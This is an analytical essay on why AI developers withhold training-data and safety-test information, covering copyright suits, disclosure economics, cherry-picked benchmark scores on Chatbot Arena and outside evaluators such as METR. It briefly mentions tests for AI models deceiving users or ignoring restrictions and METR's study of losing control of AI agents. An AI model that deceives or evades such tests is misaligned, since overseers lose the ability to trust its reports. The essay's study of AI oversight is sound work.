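Piracy lawsuits alone can't explain why nearly the whole industry is silent about its training data, but legal risk currently extends to developers that behaved fairly well too. Almost all models learn from the public web, which is full of copyrighted text, and US courts have not settled whether training on it is lawful. Even a careful developer can't be sure of its own data's legal status. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2026) point out in *The Economics of AI Training Data* that nobody can establish a dataset's legal status just by inspecting it, and that it can remain uncertain even after an investigation.

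### What developers publish about their data

The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index looks a lot like the last row of that table. Its twelve indicators on data acquisition cover where a developer got its data, including its five largest licensed sources and what it paid for them. Five more, on data properties, cover the data's size, languages and subject areas, whether outsiders have access to it, and whether the description is detailed enough for someone else to reproduce it. Wan and colleagues report that companies averaged 31 per cent on acquisition and 15 per cent on properties, and that eight of the thirteen scored zero on properties.

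| Company | Data acquisition | Data properties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IBM | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | 92% | 0% |
| Writer | 58% | 40% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% |
| Google | 33% | 0% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek | 17% | 20% |
| Amazon | 17% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% |
| Midjourney, Mistral, xAI | 0% | 0% |

Without IBM, the averages would be 25 and 8 per cent. IBM was also the only company to name its licensed sources, although the press had reported many licensing deals by then. Confidentiality clauses are a poor excuse for the low scores, because the index team generally gave the point to any company that clearly stated that a contract forbade disclosure.

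Wan and colleagues blame copyright litigation for part of this silence. That makes sense for the names of sources but much less for the properties of the data, since revealing that 5 per cent of the text is in German gives no author grounds to sue. Yet only five companies gave the size of their data, and only IBM and Writer earned any points for the other four properties. AI21 is the strangest case because it earned eleven of the twelve points on where its data came from, the legally riskier subject, but none on what the data contains. It may have earned some of the eleven by stating that it did not use a given kind of data, but its silence about size and languages looks more like caution about competitors than about lawsuits.

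### What the lawsuits brought out

Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in 2024. In the summer of 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training a chatbot on copyrighted books was lawful, but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of books from pirate websites. Anthropic, which had not told the public about those downloads, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. On 20 July 2026 Alsup's successor on the case gave the settlement final approval. Reuters calls it the largest known settlement of a US copyright case and reports that the judge rejected arguments that it was too small (*US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit*, 2026).

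The settlement also shows how many authors act on a list once they have one. It covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, and authors and publishers have claimed about 91 per cent of them, according to ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). Claiming a share of an agreed sum is much easier than suing, so a published list would not bring every author to court. But it would tell many people that they had a possible claim, and most of them would otherwise not have known.

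Evidence from one lawsuit can also prompt another. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a group of authors sued Meta over the books it used for training, and evidence about the company's activities became public. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, which tracks AI copyright cases, reports that this evidence apparently alerted a group of adult-film companies, which then sued Meta over at least 2,396 of their films. A developer's lawyers can't predict who will read a disclosure, so they have reason to advise against even disclosures that look harmless.

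In November 2025, a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI's in-house lawyers to hand over their internal messages about training datasets that the company had deleted, the legal news service Law360 reported. OpenAI had argued that the messages were privileged. The authors suing the company know that it deleted some datasets and may now learn why.

Lawsuits are a slow and incomplete substitute for voluntary disclosure. They cover only developers that are sued, they often concern models that are years old, and courts keep much of the evidence under seal. They do show that staying silent is more likely to delay the consequences of bad news than to prevent them. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (2026) listed 138 cases by the end of August.

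### Where fair use stands

US judges decide whether copying is fair use by weighing four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original work, how much of it the defendant copied, and the effect on the work's market. So far they have reached different conclusions for different AI systems. The law professor Contreras (2026) listed three decisions in a July summary, and one has since been through an appeal.

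| Case | Ruling | Position in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* | Training a competing legal search tool was not fair use | Appeals court agreed in September |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | Training was fair use, but building a library of pirated books was not | Settled |
| *Kadrey v. Meta* | Fair use, because the authors had not developed their evidence | Trial to come on other issues |
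| *In re OpenAI* | None yet | Both sides have asked for a ruling without a trial |

The judge in Meta's case thought that training would usually not be fair use, so Meta's win gives other developers little reassurance. The Third Circuit's September decision was the first by a US appeals court on AI training, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court stressed that the case was not about generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images, but that copyright lawyers expect to test its reasoning in generative AI cases almost immediately.

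The largest pending case combines about a dozen lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft, including those of the New York Times and the Authors Guild. Judge Sidney Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside groups on 6 November (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). OpenAI and Microsoft argue that their models learn from the works rather than reproduce them, while the publishers call the training unlicensed copying that creates competing products. The US government supports the developers, telling the judge that training on copyrighted texts should not expose them to broad liability (Law360, *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*). The publishers are asserting rights in 10.8 million works (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). At the legal minimum of $750 per work, damages would total $8.1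 billion.

Disclosing even a legal source of training data can add to a developer's legal exposure. In his 2025 ruling against Ross, the trial judge held that harm to a potential market for AI training data was enough to count against fair use (Ballard Spahr, 2025). A developer that publishes its licences helps to prove that such a market exists. The Copyright Alliance used this argument in its brief against OpenAI, citing, among other documents, OpenAI's own announcement of its 2023 partnership with the publisher Axel Springer.

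### What a settled rule would change

If the courts decide, as Alsup roughly held, that training is fair use but downloading pirated copies is not, the legal risk would fall only on developers that used pirated copies. Developers with lawfully obtained data would lose their main legal reason for secrecy. In the example, the developers at 60 and 80 would publish, and customers could reasonably read silence as a sign of piracy. If most developers still published nothing a year or two after such a ruling, the lawsuits were probably never the main obstacle.

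A win for authors would have opposite effects on disclosure for old and new models. For a model that a developer has already trained, each title on a published list would become a likely debt, so developers would disclose even less. But silence also prolongs the risk of a lawsuit, because authors have three years to sue, and most courts count from when an author discovers the copying or should have. Publishing a list starts that period. A developer might publish to get the three years over with if its debt were small, but not if it were in the billions.

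Developers would have to buy licences to train new models. Before the appeal decision, the law firm Stevens & Lee predicted in *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted* that a win for Thomson Reuters would speed up the trend towards licensing. A developer that had licensed all its training data could name its sources without admitting infringement, and could advertise them. Over a decade, a win for authors might produce more disclosure than a win for developers, although in the first few years it would almost certainly produce less. Some of that disclosure would probably go only to the publishers, who would want to check how developers used their work.

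For now, the most sensible course for a cautious developer is to wait, because it can publish a list of its training data later but can't withdraw one that thousands of authors have already searched. Even a developer that expects to win its case has this reason to stay silent until the courts have ruled.

The wait could be long, because any ruling by Stein can be appealed, and appeals courts in other parts of the country may disagree until the Supreme Court takes a case. The Copyright Alliance argues that judges must decide fair use case by case. If so, a single ruling would settle very little. The digital-rights group EFF, which thinks developers have the better legal argument, suspects that much of the litigation is a fight for leverage in settlement talks. If every case settles, the courts will produce no rule. Meanwhile, California's AB 2013 and the EU's required summary of training data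 have made some disclosure mandatory.

### Prices, privacy and recipes

Developers also have commercial reasons to keep their licences private. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas collected 78 data deals from announcements, company filings and press reports, and say most deals remain private. Among the 78, OpenAI agreed to pay News Corp more than $250 million over five years, Google pays Reddit $60 million a year, and HarperCollins licenses books at $5,000 a title, half of which goes to the author. Buyers and sellers negotiate each deal separately, so a developer that revealed what it had paid one publisher would show the next one how much to ask for.

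This motive explains secrecy about prices better than secrecy about names, since a developer could list its licensed sources without saying what it paid. But naming the sources would still show other publishers that the developer is willing to pay. The EFF says developers are signing as many licences as they can to head off lawsuits, and a company doing that may not want to show publishers that suing works.

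Privacy is a good reason not to publish training data, especially when it includes users' conversations, but a weak reason not to describe it. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, OpenAI accuses the newspaper of invading ChatGPT users' privacy by demanding 20 million private conversations. The complaint may be fair, but it concerns what users typed. Naming the five largest datasets used to train a model would reveal nothing about any user.

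The most persuasive of the other motives is to protect the recipe, meaning which data a developer chose, how it filtered them and in what proportions it mixed them. Rivals can copy a recipe, as they can a training method. That would explain why developers withhold facts that no author could use in court, such as the mix of languages. It would also explain why Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta let anyone download their models but reveal only the size of the training data. If the recipe is the main concern, a fair-use win would lead developers to name their sources but disclose very little else.

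Customers seldom counter these motives by demanding disclosure. In 2023 Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to cover certain copyright claims against their business customers. Like Grossman's warranties, the promise moves the risk back to the company that knows what is in the data. A bank that holds such a promise has much less need to see the list of training data. The buyers best placed to demand disclosure have therefore accepted a substitute for it. They learn little from the promise about the legal risk in the data, since developers with very different data have all made it.

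### Why IBM could publish

IBM gave the index team all the information it requested about data, and was the only company to release code that lets others train and run its model. IBM considered data important enough to spend $4 million, two-fifths of the total budget, on processing it for its Granite model, and it still described the work.

IBM had several advantages in disclosing Granite's training sources. A clean source list suits the way it already markets Granite. The model is also small, so a developer trying to build the world's most capable model would learn little from its recipe. IBM's legal risk is probably lower too, even if some of its sources turn out to be contestable. Fair-use cases depend heavily on the effect on the market for the original work, and an author would struggle to show that a tool for processing company documents had replaced a novel or a newspaper.

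In the example, IBM is the developer at 100, but a developer's position depends partly on choices it makes before training. A company that expects to publish its sources will avoid data it would be embarrassed to list. A company that has already trained on books of doubtful origin can't catch up with IBM by deciding to be open, because it would first have to train a new model on data it was willing to name.

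## Safety testing and the choice not to test

A developer knows what data and how much compute it used to train a model, but it knows how the model behaves in a safety test only if someone has run the test. When a developer publishes no result, outsiders can't tell whether it is hiding a bad one or never ran the test, which makes it easier for developers with bad results to stay silent.

### Hiding among the untested

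*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) tries to explain why managers withhold facts, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without harming the business. Verrecchia's explanation, that disclosure informs rivals, doesn't apply to such facts. Dye argued that investors don't know whether the manager has a forecast. A manager without one can't prove it, so investors can't tell that manager from one hiding bad news. Jung and Kwon developed the model in 1988, and Smith works through it in a Stanford lecture, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*.

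Suppose that the safety levels of AI models are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that each developer has test results with probability p, however safe its model is. Buyers know p, but they can't see who has results. Developers with results publish them if their level is at or above a threshold T. The silent developers are then a mixture of two groups. The untested make up a share 1 − p of all developers and have an average level of 50. Those hiding a result make up a share p × T/100 and have an average level of T/2. Buyers pay every silent developer the average of the mixture, and a developer exactly at the threshold does equally well either way:

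T = [(1 − p) × 50 + (p × T/100) × T/2] ÷ [(1 − p) + (p × T/100)].

The solution is T = 100 × s/(1 + s), where s is the square root of 1 − p. If three developers in four have results, s is 0.5 and the threshold is 33. A quarter of all developers are untested, with an average level of 50, and another quarter are hiding results that average about 17. The two groups together average 33, so buyers pay the right price for the silent group as a whole.

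| Chance that results exist | Lowest level published | Developers that stay silent | Developers hiding a result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 41 | 71% | 21% |
| 75% | 33 | 50% | 25% |
| 90% | 24 | 32% | 22% |
| 99% | 9 | 10% | 9% |

Unravelling stops partway even though publishing is free and buyers make no mistakes. In every row of the table, buyers pay developers that hide results twice the average value of their models. Even when 99 developers in 100 have results, some can hide poor ones because buyers can't tell them apart from the few that have none. As testing spreads through an industry, hidden results become more common at first, and they become rare only when almost everyone tests.

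Untested developers lose, because their models have an average level of 50 but sell at 33. They would gladly prove that they had no test results if they could. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) assume that a firm couldn't hire an independent auditor to certify this, because the auditor couldn't discover whether the firm had a result. They also assume that a government could discover whether a firm had one. They admit that the two assumptions are in some tension, but a government can issue subpoenas and make people testify under oath.

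Smith advises using Dye's model only where investors are unsure whether the firm knows anything. Drug trials fit well, since their results arrive at unpredictable times. Earnings forecasts fit less well, because it is hard to see how a firm could know nothing useful about its own earnings. Similarly, nobody doubts that OpenAI knows how much compute it used for its latest model, so Dye's model can't explain why it keeps the figure to itself. It is much less obvious whether a developer has tested its model for a particular kind of deception, so Dye's model may apply there.

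The model also implies that when levels follow a bell curve, the chance that a firm discloses doesn't depend on the average level. A developer known for safe models would therefore be no more likely to publish its results than one known for risky models. Buyers would also think better of the first developer if it stayed silent, so its results would have to be better to be worth publishing.

### Whether to run the test

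So far, chance has decided who has results, but in practice developers choose whether to test. Suppose buyers assume that nobody tests and pay 50 for any model without published results. A developer that tests in secret gets a result above 50 half the time, which it publishes, receiving 75 on average. The other half of the time it says nothing and still receives 50. It can therefore expect 62.5, or 12.5 more than without testing, so it will run any test that costs less than 12.5.

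Suppose a law requires the developer to publish every result. The developer then receives whatever level the test reveals, which is 50 on average, the same as without a test. Because it no longer gains on average from testing, any cost would deter it. If a bad result would also bring lawsuits, the developer would turn down even a free test.

A company that must disclose its test results may choose to test less. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to disclose whatever it found. They trace the idea to Matthews and Postlewaite's *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1984), published as an article the following year, and Shavell's *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994).

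A developer that tests in secret has an advantage only while buyers don't suspect it. If buyers learn that developers test and hide the results, they will pay less for a system with no published results, which makes testing more attractive. Suppose they will pay only 20 for such a system. A developer that tests will publish four times in five, receiving 60 on average, and will otherwise receive 20, so it can expect 52. That is 32 more than it would receive without testing. A test costing 30 is therefore worth running, though it was not while buyers trusted developers that published nothing.

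At that cost, the industry could settle into either of two patterns. In one, nobody tests, and buyers pay 50 for every model. In the other, everybody tests and publishes, because buyers assume the worst about any developer that stays silent. Developers still receive 50 on average in the second pattern, but each has spent 30 on testing. Shavell concludes that when disclosure is voluntary, sellers have too strong an incentive to investigate, and that society does better if they must disclose what they know.

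That conclusion fits safety tests less well. Shavell distinguishes information that only reveals something's value early from information that can increase that value. A safety result can increase value because a developer that finds a dangerous flaw can repair it or hold the model back. Extra tests that look wasteful in the example could therefore be worth their cost to the public.

Polinsky and Shavell later showed that either voluntary or mandatory disclosure can be better for society. In their model, testing costs some firms more than others, and consumers can't see which firms tested. In the example, suppose developers' testing costs are spread evenly between 0 and 60. If disclosure is voluntary, about 24 per cent of developers test, 13 per cent publish a result and 11 per cent hide one. If they must publish whatever they find, none tests, and the public learns nothing.

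The real effect of a disclosure mandate is unlikely to be this extreme. Polinsky and Shavell find that testing keeps some of its value under a mandate, because a firm that knows how risky its product is can set a better price. But testing is worth less to the firm than under voluntary disclosure, and probably less than it is worth to society (exactly half as much, if the demand curve is a straight line). A mandate gives consumers the bad news along with the good, and they no longer suspect honest firms without results of hiding bad ones. Voluntary disclosure leads to more testing, and so more good news. Polinsky and Shavell could not find a simple rule for which effect is larger.

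Whether a disclosure mandate would help in AI depends largely on why developers test. Suppose three-quarters of them would test under any rule, because they need the results to improve their models, and the rest never test. In that case, as the table shows, half of all developers would publish voluntarily, and a mandate would raise this to three-quarters. But a mandate would do harm if developers tested mainly to have something to advertise.

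Large AI developers probably test for their own benefit when a failure would embarrass them or drive customers away, such as when users can easily trick the model into giving harmful answers. They have less private reason to find out whether the model could help someone make a pathogen, because most of the harm would fall on other people and a bad result might oblige the company to add expensive safeguards under its own safety framework. A mandate to disclose results, without a requirement to test, is therefore most likely to discourage the tests that matter most to the public.

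Developers also have some idea of what a test will find before they run it, because they have seen how the previous model did and have worked with the new one for months. Earlier legal scholarship, summarised in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, concluded that mandatory disclosure leads to the best possible outcome when buyer and seller start out equally informed. The article shows that this no longer holds when owners know more than buyers about their assets before investigating them. An AI developer with this advantage can skip the tests it expects to go badly.

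### Rules that require results but not tests

A law that requires developers to publish every safety result but lets them choose which tests to run can make the public record look better than it should, because the tests they skip would mostly have produced bad results.

One remedy is to require testing as well as disclosure. Polinsky and Shavell agree that a disclosure mandate would not harm testing if a government could regulate testing perfectly, but they doubt that regulators know enough to do so. They cite American rules that require bicycle makers to test the brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds but not for a heavier one, and mattress makers to test against a flame for 30 minutes but not for toxic smoke. An AI regulator could similarly require tests for known dangers, such as help with biological weapons or hacking, but it would struggle to require a test for a kind of misbehaviour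 that nobody outside the company had thought of.

Heavier penalties for hiding results may not help either. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, studied a seller who owes damages if he knew an estimate of an asset's value and kept it from buyers. The seller discloses less often when the damages are higher or when he is more likely to get caught. This is likely because buyers will pay more for an asset without disclosure if they expect compensation should the seller turn out to have hidden something. That higher price gives the seller more reason to stay silent. People harmed by an AI model they never bought are not part of the sale, so the result may not carry over to them.

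Polinsky and Shavell find that under strict liability, where a firm pays for all the harm its product causes, mandatory and voluntary disclosure lead to the same outcome. Consumers know they will be compensated, so they don't need to know the risk, and the firm includes the expected payments in its price. Under negligence, where a firm pays only if it was careless, the outcomes can still differ. Strict liability for AI models would remove customers' need for test results, but a catastrophe could cost far more than any developer could pay.

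A seller that must test can still choose a test that reveals little. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) finds that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate a market in which sellers choose the test and can hide the result. A regulator could improve on this by raising the standard for a pass. AI developers' safety frameworks resemble pass/fail tests because they depend on whether a model has crossed a defined threshold. A reader who learns only that a model stayed below the threshold doesn't know how close it came.

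### What developers published in 2025

Wan and colleagues' 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index found that every company it covered except Midjourney published capability tests at release, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published tests of the harm their models might cause.

| What the company disclosed | Companies, out of 13 |
| --- | --- |
| Results of capability tests, at release | 12 |
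| A list of the risks it considered | 9 |
| The level of risk it would find unacceptable | 7 |
| The outside parties it hired to assess risks | 5 |
| Results of risk tests, at release | 4 |
| How well its safeguards work | 3 |

Capability scores help to sell a model, as Wan and colleagues point out, whereas reporting risks could expose a developer to lawsuits from the people harmed. At least five companies named the risks they had considered but published no risk results at release. Naming a risk does a developer little harm, since almost everyone lists the same ones, but a result shows how one model performed.

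The zero scores don't show whether the nine companies hid bad results. The index team gave the point only to companies that had evaluated risks before release and disclosed the results at release. A company that never tested, one that tested but didn't publish the results, and one that published a month late all score zero. Dye described the same uncertainty, and even a team of researchers with access to the companies' staff didn't resolve it.

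The gap between capability and risk is also smaller in points. Companies earned 40 per cent of the points on capabilities and 32 per cent on risks. Anthropic and OpenAI did better on risks than on capabilities, with 60 per cent against 25, partly because the team awarded capability points for items that no company disclosed, such as the overlap between training data and test questions. Lack of interest in safety testing therefore describes the leading developers poorly, although it may fit some of the others. Alibaba, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI earned no points on risks.

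Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that almost all leading developers publish results on capability benchmarks, but few do so on benchmarks for responsible AI, a category that includes safety, fairness and privacy. Because everyone runs capability tests, an outsider who sees no capability score can safely assume that the developer ran the test and disliked the result. A missing fairness score is much weaker evidence of a bad result, because the developer may not have run the test.

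### Late and missing system cards

Three releases in 2025 show how developers can use this uncertainty or lose it. Before publishing any documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the first of the three, Google said it had tested the model. It published a short model card within weeks and a longer technical report in June.

In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 with no system card, and a spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model would not get one because it was not a frontier model. In July, xAI released Grok 4 without a system card. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said publicly that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but xAI did not publish a card until August.

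Once people speaking for Google and xAI said that safety tests existed, customers could no longer attribute the missing results to a lack of testing. Fully sceptical customers would have assumed the worst until the results appeared. No evidence has emerged that either company lost customers over the delay, perhaps because people expected the results eventually. Publishing a model card late also lets a company avoid disclosing results when a new model gets the most attention, and the index team's rule about publishing at release penalises this delay.

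OpenAI gave a different reason for releasing GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. This is reasonable if the model is clearly weaker than one the company has already tested. But the developer decides which models count as frontier, and customers can't easily judge whether a smaller or cheaper model has new problems.

OpenAI had moved away from this position by the end of 2025. In December it published an *Update to GPT-5 System Card* for GPT-5.2, although it described the safety measures as largely the same as for earlier models in the series. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a card published on 7 October for an update to two existing models, has sections on users under 18, attempts to trick the model, mental health, false statements, whether the model obeys restrictions, and how honest it is with users when its search tool is broken.

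A routine like this may be more valuable than any single result. Once a developer has published the same test for several models in a row, outsiders will reasonably assume that it also ran the test on the next one. If that result is missing, they can draw the sceptical inference that it was poor. In the disclosure model, p is then close to 1 for that test, and the developer has to publish even rather poor results. This would help to explain why the long cards of 2026 contain unflattering findings. New legal duties would also help to explain it, and the cards alone can't separate the two causes.

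The routine produces the clutter that Grossman warned about. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that much of OpenAI's November card has to be included in case something goes wrong, but looks just as a reader would expect. The routine also covers only the tests that a developer has chosen to repeat.

Campsie and colleagues note that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all released new models in the first week of September 2026. Most models now come with some mix of test results, system cards and technical reports. But the companies often run different tests, so a reader who finds a result in OpenAI's card and nothing comparable in Meta's can't tell whether Meta ran the test. A common list of tests would expose hidden results better than longer cards would, because readers could see which listed tests had no published result.

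Some testing now happens before a model's public release. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the US government's request, so that officials could have its capabilities assessed, and released it to everyone on 9 July. Government testing addresses the possibility that a developer never tested its model, but it does not give customers the results.

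### When results are dangerous to publish

Protecting the public is another reason for developers to withhold some results. If a developer published a detailed account of how a model helped testers plan a biological attack, attackers would learn which model to use and which steps it was good at, and perhaps how to phrase the request. Unlike the harm from informing rivals or lawyers, this harm would fall mainly on people other than the developer.

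Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), several of whom worked at Google DeepMind, propose in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that developers share information with selected recipients instead of publishing it. Governments would receive all of it, including plans for future training runs. Other developers and independent experts would receive only the information about risks, incidents and safeguards, and developers would have to contribute information to receive any. Recipients would need enough security to stop the information from spreading. Some information is hard to classify because a technique for controlling a model may also be a commercially valuable way to improve it.

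Kolt and colleagues expect reporting to make developers more careful, since less cautious companies would face more scrutiny and invest more in safety. In the simple example, a duty to report instead deters testing. Both effects are plausible, and the effect of scrutiny would probably be stronger if recipients could see which tests a developer had skipped. If they could see only the results, the cautious developer that tests most would have the most bad news to report.

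Parts of such a system already existed by July 2025, when the Future of Life Institute compared developers' commitments. Anthropic had promised to notify the US government if a model needed stronger protection than the company's ordinary security standard provided. Google DeepMind said only that it "aims to share information" with the authorities when a model reached a critical capability and posed a material risk that the company had not reduced. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had also agreed to tell each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The institute found it unclear how they were using the agreement.

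Security is a better reason for withholding the details of a test than for withholding its conclusion. OpenAI labelled Astra's hacking ability "Critical" without publishing instructions for an attack. The label warns customers and governments but gives attackers very little help. Developers can also discuss security in general terms. Wan and colleagues report that 8 of the 13 companies in the 2025 index disclosed how they protect their models from theft, including Anthropic and Google, even though both cited security as a reason for withholding other information.

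When some developers have a legitimate reason for silence, others can stay silent without one, as happens with compute figures when disclosure costs are hidden. Suppose every developer tests, but a quarter can't publish safely, whatever their model's level. The threshold for publishing is again 33, and developers with merely embarrassing results can be mistaken for those whose results are dangerous to publish.

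But the models that are too dangerous to describe are usually also the ones with bad test results. If only models scoring below 25 were too dangerous to describe, every developer with a higher score would publish, and buyers would correctly conclude that a silent developer's model was among the most dangerous. Withholding the details would then hide very little about the level of risk. This holds only if buyers know that every developer has tested. Otherwise, a developer might be silent to protect the public, to protect itself, or because it has no results to report.

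Outside auditors could reduce this doubt without making the details public. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes giving independent experts deep and secure access to developers' non-public information to evaluate the companies' systems and check their safety claims. An auditor could confirm that a developer had run a test and that the published summary was fair. Polinsky and Shavell assumed that no private auditor could find out whether a firm was holding a result, and an auditor who saw only the files a developer chose to show still couldn't.

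## Published results that are selected or cannot be checked

A developer can mislead readers with a published test score if nobody can repeat the test or if the developer has left out its other scores. When outsiders can't check a claim, a bad developer can make it as easily as a good developer can. Outsiders can catch a false score only by rerunning the test, even though a specific number looks more credible than a general claim. They learn little from even a true score if the developer chose it from a dozen.

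### Scores that outsiders can't repeat

For the 2025 transparency index, Wan and colleagues counted a test as reproducible only if the developer had released its code and prompts, because small choices in running a test can greatly change the score. Of the 12 companies that published capability tests, only AI21 Labs and IBM gave outsiders enough to repeat them. Of the four that published risk tests, only IBM did. Three companies reported how well their safeguards worked, but none released what an outsider would need to confirm it.

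AI21 Labs and IBM also let anyone download their models, so an outsider can run the exact model the company tested. Most of the other companies run their models on their own servers, where they could change a model after testing it.

A score can be reproducible and still too high. Suppose a model memorised the answers to 20 of 100 test questions during training and has an even chance of getting each of the others right. It will score about 60, instead of the 50 expected without memorisation, and rerunning the test will give about the same score. Finding the problem requires comparing the test with the training data. Most developers keep that data secret, which weakens the evidence about what their models can do, and none of the 13 companies adequately reported the overlap.

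### The best of ten

Suppose a developer has ten versions of a model, all equally good, with a true score of 50. Each test result contains a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points, about what to expect from 100 questions when the model has an even chance on each. The developer tests all ten versions and publishes the highest score. On average that score is

50 + 5 × 1.54 = 57.7,

where 1.54 is the average size of the largest of ten random draws from a standard bell curve. The gain grows with both the number of versions and the size of the error:

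| Versions tested | Average best score, error of 5 points | Average best score, error of 2.5 points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 52.8 | 51.4 |
| 10 | 57.7 | 53.8 |
| 20 | 59.3 | 54.7 |
| 27 | 60.0 | 55.0 |

Halving the error takes four times as many questions. Testing the winning version again on new questions takes less work and brings its average score back to 50.

If a competitor has a better model, at 55, but runs the test only once, it will usually look worse than the developer that ran the test ten times, although both published true results. Buyers could correct for this if they knew how many versions each developer had tested, but only the developer knows that number. In Milgrom's example, the customer could discount the salesman's three best facts because she knew that he had ten.

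If half of developers test one version and half test ten, and buyers can't tell which are which, the best buyers can do is subtract the average inflation of 3.8 points from every score. A developer that tested one version then loses 3.8 points on average, while one that tested ten still gains 3.8. The first developer can't avoid this loss by announcing that it tested only once, because nobody can check that it ran no other tests, so its best response is to test ten versions too.

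### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where users type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to rank models on a leaderboard, and developers advertise high positions. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analyzed records of 2 million of these comparisons and found that a few large developers had privately tested many versions and published only the best. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to the release of Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images, for a total of 43. The researchers found no private versions from academic laboratories.

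Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, as the paper discloses. Cohere also tried private testing itself. The team entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the gap between the identical copies was within the margin of error. That is correct, but a developer with both scores would publish the higher one and so benefit from the error. The margins were about 21 points either way. If these are the usual 95 per cent margins, the best of 27 equally good versions would score about 21 points too high.

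The two sides disagree about the size of the effect. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points, although a summary box in the same paper gives a gain of 100 points from only ten versions. LMArena replied that such figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. It estimated that the gain was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it would fall towards zero as new votes arrived.

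They are partly describing different things. Some of the gain from picking the best version is luck, which disappears with new votes. The rest is real, because the developer finds the version that voters like most. LMArena calls this a good thing, since a benchmark should help people find the best model. That is fair if the developer then releases the version it tested. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena then added the version that people could download.

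LMArena also denied that it had a secret policy, saying that its rules had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several anonymous versions, receive the results privately and withdraw a version before its test is complete. If a developer releases a model that it tested this way, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. The new votes remove most of the luck from the score, but readers still don't learn how many versions the developer rejected. Singh and colleagues had asked for every score to be published permanently and for a public limit on private versions, for example three at a time.

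Private testing also lets developers see what Arena's users ask, because Arena's policy is to share conversations from these tests with them. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's final training from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. LMArena answered that the related test doesn't represent the live leaderboard because it has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge.

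### Outside evaluators

The most direct remedy is for an outsider to run the test. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers could lose control of AI agents, test internal models and review unpublished evidence. METR wrote a private report for each company and then one public report. The companies could decide which of their unpublished evidence METR disclosed, but had no other editorial control.

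METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* openly describes the limits of this arrangement. METR showed the companies a draft a week before publication, for notice rather than approval. But METR depends on good relations with them, and it acknowledges that this is partly why it offered them a "silent exit" and rarely contested their redactions. It also removed some supporting details without saying so in the text. If "silent exit" means that a company could withdraw without public mention, readers can't tell whether an absent company never joined or left after seeing its private report. The four companies in the public report could then be a sample selected for favorable results.

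Outside checks also seem rare in safety research. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten AI alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The sample is tiny and only one person coded it, but even the upper end of the margin of error puts the share of papers citing such a check at 28 per cent. For tests of commercial models, the Frontier Model Forum describes outside assessments as a way to confirm a developer's claims and add expertise "where appropriate", which in practice lets the developer decide when that is.

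### Who pays the evaluator

Apollo Research evaluates models for several developers and charges them for the work. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it asks for a fair market price, refuses any fee that depends on the result, and takes no other grants or investments from companies it evaluates. It also keeps staff off an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the company.

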